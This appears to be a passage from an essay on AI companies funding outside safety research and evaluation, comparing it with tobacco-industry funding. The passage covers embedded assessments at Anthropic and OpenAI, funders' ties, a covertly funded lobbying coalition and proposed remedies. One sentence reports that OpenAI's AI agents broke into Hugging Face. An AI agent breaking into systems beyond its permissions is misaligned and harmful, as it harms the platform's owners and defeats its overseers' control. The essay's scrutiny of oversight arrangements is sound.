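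In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's findings on the speed-up also led to calls for new regulation, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. Anthropic therefore let an outsider publish inconvenient findings, which is stronger evidence of independence than a written promise. But readers still can't check most of the evidence behind those findings and have to trust METR's judgement of it.

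*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges is right about Anthropic's power to do this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic would be embarrassed to drop METR, because it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but that is a weaker constraint than a law. METR's money comes from its own donors, though, so it could carry on if Anthropic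 dropped it.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get employee-like access. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI then published principles giving a company time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them and allowing it to ask for redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. The terms differ by assessor.

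Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the individual staff members and decides on every request for more access. It can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

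Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its working conditions as essential. The right is useful because readers can at least see where the gaps are.

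METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training that rewards the model for success), and can set its own priorities within that run. The main audience for Goodfire's work, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He credits OpenAI with choosing good evaluators when nobody forced it to, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

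Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. The ban on publishing results about internal models, which Transluce accepted, keeps the public from learning about the systems it knows least about, though some caution about trade secrets is reasonable.

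### Money that depends on AI shares

Some money reaches outside researchers through charities whose wealth comes, or may soon come, from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit parent of OpenAI's business, owns 26% of that business. In January 2026, this stake made up most of the foundation's roughly $130 billion in assets, and all but one of the foundation's board members also sat on the company's board. Critics told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that such a board can't make independent decisions. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, presented the link as an advantage because the foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds.

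The same link gives the foundation a financial reason to dislike bad news about OpenAI's products. Global Action to End Smoking, which put most of its PMI money into corporate bonds, has less reason to care about PMI's sales. The overlap also affects the embedded assessments, because Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI calls independent but which is part of the foundation's board.

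Some evidence suggests that the foundation tolerates critics. It gave $450,000 to PICO California, a community organising network in a coalition that campaigns for more separation between the foundation and OpenAI. The grant put no limits on PICO's advocacy beyond the usual legal ones, and PICO planned to stay in the coalition. However, OpenAI subpoenaed members of the coalition during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, and some of them saw this as intimidation.

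Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a more distant case. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research. OpenAI later brought in Redwood and METR to investigate how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Most of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

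Coefficient nevertheless has personal ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and used to lead Coefficient's predecessor, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He had moved to Anthropic by the time he helped write *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". None of these ties shows that Anthropic influences the grants, and Coefficient was paying for AI safety work years before the companies were worth much.

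The source of the money may change, though. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be a main channel for their giving once the company sells shares to the public. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that budgets for scrutinising AI companies will then rise and fall with those companies' value. If a serious accident wiped out much of that value, evaluators could lose funding just when their work mattered most. This is a forecast, and Coefficient could reduce the risk by selling donated shares early.

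### A campaign with a hidden funder

The clearest case of concealment involves advocacy rather than research. In 2026 the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child safety groups to support a California bill that would require AI companies to check users' ages and add protections for minors. OpenAI and Common Sense Media had backed the bill as a compromise between their rival ballot proposals. Several groups joined the coalition without knowing that OpenAI was its sole funder, according to a San Francisco Standard investigation summarised in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

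OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo. In a general statement from June, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that advocacy groups should be honest about whom they represent and should not astroturf, or disguise a paid campaign as a grassroots one. The statement did not mention the coalition. The episode is also awkward for the Youth AI Safety Institute, because its parent organisation, Common Sense Media, was OpenAI's partner on the bill. The reports do not accuse Common Sense Media of hiding the money.

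### The terms side by side

The table covers research and testing only, so it leaves out the coalition.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses topics and grantees | Who controls publication | Who controls access to models and data | Who can end the support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The foundation, 2017–2023 | PMI | The foundation, within the purpose set in the pledge agreement | Grantees, as the foundation promised | Little needed: the products were on sale | PMI, if the foundation changed its purpose; both together, by amending the agreement |
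| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and philanthropic donors | The companies' Forum; Meridian until 2025 | Not stated in the announcements | The companies | The donors, by not adding money |
| The Alignment Project | OpenAI (about a fifth), with public, philanthropic and other industry backers | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated in OpenAI's announcement | The companies; the project offers some computing power | Each backer, for its own share |
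| OpenAI's mental health grants | OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Philanthropies, individuals, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest | The institute | The institute | Nobody, for products on sale; the companies, for the rest | Each funder, for its own share |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; AI companies give free tokens | Anthropic picks the evaluator | METR, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | Anthropic | Anthropic, for access; donors, for money |
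| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Varies: METR and Transluce take no fee, Apollo usually charges one | OpenAI picks the assessors and agrees the scope with them | The assessors, subject to redactions and delays | OpenAI | OpenAI, for access |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | Coefficient | Unclear | The companies | Coefficient |

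## How far does the comparison with AI companies hold?

Academics were comparing technology companies with tobacco companies before ChatGPT was released. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) identified four aims behind tobacco companies' payments to universities: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' decisions, to influence what individual scientists studied, and to find sympathetic academics who could be useful later. They asked whether technology companies' grants could serve the same aims. The title alludes to the Whitecoat Project, in which people working for PMI secretly looked for European scientists who might testify against rules on secondhand smoke.

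Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could establish the funding of 149, of whom 77 (52%) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. The share was 58% both among professors who had published on AI ethics (19 of 33) and among AI professors in general. The figures show how much the field relied on company money, but they don't show that companies singled out ethicists as likely critics.

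Abdalla and Abdalla admit that they cannot show technology companies' intent. Outsiders know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced them to release internal documents, and no lawsuit had forced technology companies to release documents about their grants. Academics who read early drafts of the paper could not see how funding might sway anyone, so Abdalla and Abdalla chose tobacco partly for its shock value, which is a fair way to get readers' attention but adds nothing to the evidence.

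Abdalla and Abdalla cite two articles critical of PMI's foundation but never discuss the foundation itself. Their main example is the Council for Tobacco Research, which spent most of its money on subjects other than the health effects of smoking. They end the paper by adapting a line from a 2001 article in which Yach and a co-author called academic naivety about tobacco companies inexcusable. Yach later ran the foundation.

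*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, uses tobacco as an example of hidden evidence. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they drowned out outsiders who were finding the same thing. The report therefore recommends transparency, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. It explicitly does not suggest that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives.

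*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies bend regulation to their own interests. It counts 249 instances of 27 mechanisms, one of which is paying for research, in 100 news articles. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, AI companies use techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The count of instances depends a good deal on judgement, though. Two people coded each article, and before discussing their answers they agreed completely on only 21 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35. Most of the instances also concern public messaging and compliance with the law, so the study adds little on research grants.

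These comparisons are based mainly on the older tobacco bodies and the industry's conduct in the second half of the twentieth century. Those bodies helped the industry dispute that smoking caused disease, which the foundation never did.

### How money can shift a field without dishonesty

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company can change what a field believes even if every researcher is honest. One way is industrial selection, in which the company funds researchers whose methods or interests already suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. Makers of drugs for irregular heartbeats, for example, funded scientists whose methods tended to make the drugs look safe and effective, and many of those scientists became leaders in the field.

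Suppose that 100 researchers each complete one study a year on whether chatbots harm their users. Half of them run two-week experiments, which find harm 20% of the time. The other half follow users for a year and find harm 60% of the time. Overall, 40 of the 100 studies find harm. Now suppose an AI company pays each of the two-week researchers for two extra studies a year and asks for nothing in return. Of the 200 studies, 60 find harm, or 30%. Universities then hire people with long publication lists, until 70 of the 100 researchers run two-week experiments with the company's funding. The share of studies that find harm falls to 25%, although nobody has faked or hidden a result.

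A reader who checked any one of these papers would find nothing wrong with it. Either method could be better. If the year-long studies were badly designed, the company's money would have improved the field by accident. But the company gains from the two-week method whether or not it is better, so its choice to fund that method isn't evidence that the method is good.

Companies can also fund good research on causes of a harm other than their own products, a practice Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial distraction. Coca-Cola paid for studies of how inactivity leads to obesity. Social media companies have supported a lot of research on why users share false stories, and much less on how the platforms' design spreads them. An AI company could do the same by paying for research on careless users.

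The third problem is data that only the company has. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for the data. After they had published several papers, it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political leanings Facebook had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate. In a later project on the 2020 US election, Meta ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, and the published papers did not mention them. Academics could therefore follow every rule of good practice and still study a platform with less harmful content than usual.

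### Evidence from technology research

The most detailed figures come from social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The researchers searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received funding from them, or published with their staff, recently enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers themselves showed any link to industry. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

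This definition is broad, since a past project with a Microsoft employee counts even if the paper is about Twitter. But journals' rules are broad too, and the search missed a lot. The researchers checked journal editors' CVs and found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

Industry ties were most common in research on how people share misinformation and least common in research on how platforms work. Industrial selection and distraction would both produce this pattern. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the money changed what researchers studied or went to people who were already studying it. The distinction matters less for the field as a whole than it seems, because the balance of topics shifts in both cases. AI safety may well have the same disclosure problem, since many of its researchers also move between companies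 and universities, but nobody can estimate its size from social media papers.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) come closer to the subject in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and six American universities, and classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, and largely left the study of bias to the universities. A keyword search of the full collection found that just 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

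Strauss and colleagues accuse the companies of severe neglect, but a gap of two percentage points is weak support for blaming company incentives. The companies devoted about twice as large a share of their output to factual errors and hallucinations as the universities did. Both groups neglected the effects of AI in everyday use, and the universities may have done so because they lacked the data. The study also compares papers by their authors' employers and doesn't trace who paid for the university papers, so it can't show how company grants affect outside research.

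In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) traced funding through the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with company funding peaked at 11% in 2020 and was 9% in 2022, the last year they covered. Abdalla and Abdalla's figure of 58% is far higher because it counts company money received at any point in a career, while Gnewuch and Ruas count only money for a particular paper. Company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Papers in all three groups tended to cite others in their own group, and company-funded papers did so least, so the "insularity" that Gnewuch and Ruas report is not unique to company-funded papers.

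The paper's figures suggest that company-funded work gets more attention than its volume would predict. That may be because companies fund influential groups and release widely used tools. The paper doesn't separate out safety research or test whether the findings are biased. Comparing the topics and results of a few hundred AI safety papers by who paid for them and who supplied the models would give much better evidence, but none of these studies does that.

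### The closest parallel

An AI company can easily reject a comparison with the Council for Tobacco Research. The council helped the industry cast doubt on the danger of its product, whereas many AI companies have published frameworks that set out when their models would become dangerous enough to require action.

PMI's foundation is harder to dismiss because it also admitted that smoking kills. Yet its stated purposes favoured remedies that PMI could sell over measures such as tobacco taxes. An AI company could likewise concede that its models are risky and then pay for safety research that helps it release them, such as work on alignment, testing and monitoring. Research on strict liability, licensing or slower development would be the counterpart of research on tobacco taxes.

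AI companies are probably less keen to pay for research that makes the case against releasing their products than for research on alignment and testing, and there is some evidence for this. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' own safety research concentrates on alignment and testing, and the companies' own association now sets the AI Safety Fund's priorities.

But alignment research differs from research on nicotine pouches because even a government that decided to slow AI down would still want to know how to make models do what people intend. A test for dangerous abilities can also give a company a reason to hold a model back. Strauss and colleagues list company papers on regulation and standard setting, so companies do allow some work on these subjects. Company money probably tilts safety research towards remedies compatible with release, but how far is unknown, because none of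 the studies counted grants for research on limiting or delaying release. Researchers could check this by comparing the topics that company-backed and publicly funded programmes support.

### Where the cases differ

AI's harms are less settled than those of cigarettes. Abdalla and Abdalla concede this, and add that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. This is a good reason not to treat an AI company's grant as morally equivalent to a cigarette maker's, but it doesn't make bias less of a concern, because a funder can influence a debate most while the evidence is still coming in. The foundation also worked on open questions, such as how well newer nicotine products help smokers quit.

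Safety researchers also need access that only the companies can give. A rule against all cooperation would leave outsiders testing old or public models while the companies alone studied the new ones. However, researchers can accept access without accepting money. METR does this, apart from its free use of models. Control over access also gives AI companies a power over researchers that PMI never had. The independent observer of Meta's 2020 election research called that arrangement "independence by permission", and the phrase fits most of the evaluators now working inside AI companies.

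Several companies share the cost of AI funding, whereas PMI paid for its foundation alone, but this difference is only a limited defence of AI funding. Rival cigarette makers jointly paid for the Council for Tobacco Research because they all stood to lose if the public believed that smoking caused cancer. AI companies have a similar common interest in avoiding costly rules. Rivalry sometimes exposes damaging facts about one company. Oracle helped fund a group that investigated Google's payments to academics, and Google responded by questioning the group's work because of who paid for it. A government or an unconnected charity is a more useful co-funder than a second AI company because its interests are different.

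Outside bodies with company support have also published findings that the companies would not have chosen. METR's doubts about Anthropic's warning threshold and Common Sense Media's harsh rating of ChatGPT-5 both count in favour of the current arrangements. But METR takes no fees from Anthropic, and the rating predates Common Sense Media's institute, so neither case properly tests what happens when a funded body criticises its funder. We also can't learn from critical findings which studies went unfunded. Abdalla and Abdalla have no doubt that the Council for Tobacco Research also funded a good deal of sound science.

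The last difference is money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the $43.8 billion that Meta spent on research and development in 2024 with the $267 million that the US government spent on grants to study misinformation over four years. The comparison is uneven because most of Meta's budget goes to building products, but 1% of that budget would still exceed the federal total. Yach made the same argument about tobacco research, and he was partly right. Scarce funding is a reason to take company money if the alternative is no research, but it also gives that money more influence because there is little other funding to balance it.

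### Possible remedies

Refusing company-funded research is the simplest answer, and much of the tobacco control field chose it. AI research would lose more by doing the same. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities they compared, so a journal that excluded company-funded work would lose much of what the field reads. The tobacco boycott was also based on internal documents that proved decades of deceit, and Abdalla and Abdalla accept that they have no comparable evidence against technology companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject an "absolute firewall" between academics and companies because cooperation gives academics data and gets their ideas into products.

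Abdalla and Abdalla would cut financial ties more selectively. They think researchers who study how technology affects society should be financially independent of the companies, while company money could still support technical work. This division suits AI safety badly, because finding out whether a model deceives its users is both technical work and a study of the product's harms. It might suit a university where one group builds faster chips and another studies discrimination. A workable version would apply to anyone who judges whether a company's models are safe, as METR's ban on company fees already does.

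Disclosure takes little effort and should happen anyway. Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to post a complete funding history online. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest repeated prompts during publication, a database shared between journals, and retraction when authors fail to disclose. Their later figures on social media papers show why voluntary declarations are not enough. But in the invented example, even perfect disclosure would only let readers know who paid for the two-week experiments, and would not lead to any more year-long studies.

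Funding the neglected studies would restore the original share of studies that find harm. If a public funder paid each of the original 50 researchers running year-long studies for two extra studies, matching the company's support for the other 50, there would be 300 studies, and 120 of them would find harm. That is 40%, the same as before the company began funding research.

The 3–5% of research budgets that Matias and Epps propose could pay for this. Applied to all of Meta's 2024 research and development spending, it would come to between $1.3 billion and $2.2 billion a year, at least 130 times what the AI Safety Fund has received in total. Matias and Epps mean AI companies' research budgets, so the actual sum would depend on what counts as research. Who hands out the money matters more than the percentage, because if each company chose its own grantees, a fixed share would pay for industrial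 selection on a larger scale.

A jointly funded body could make those choices instead, as the Health Effects Institute does for research on air pollution. An AI version would need a government to match the companies' payments, and agreements long enough that funders could not end them over one unwelcome report. The Alignment Project comes close to this arrangement, though its backers can decide not to renew their funding.

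Such a body still couldn't make a company open its models or its records. Bak-Coleman and colleagues look to laws for that, such as the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lays the groundwork for compulsory access to platforms' data. They want independent boards to decide which researchers get access, and secure facilities where researchers can analyse private records without copying them. They also propose an international panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to assess the research and press companies for data. The panel would have to check its own members' ties to industry, and nearly all of the most published authors in social media research have such ties.
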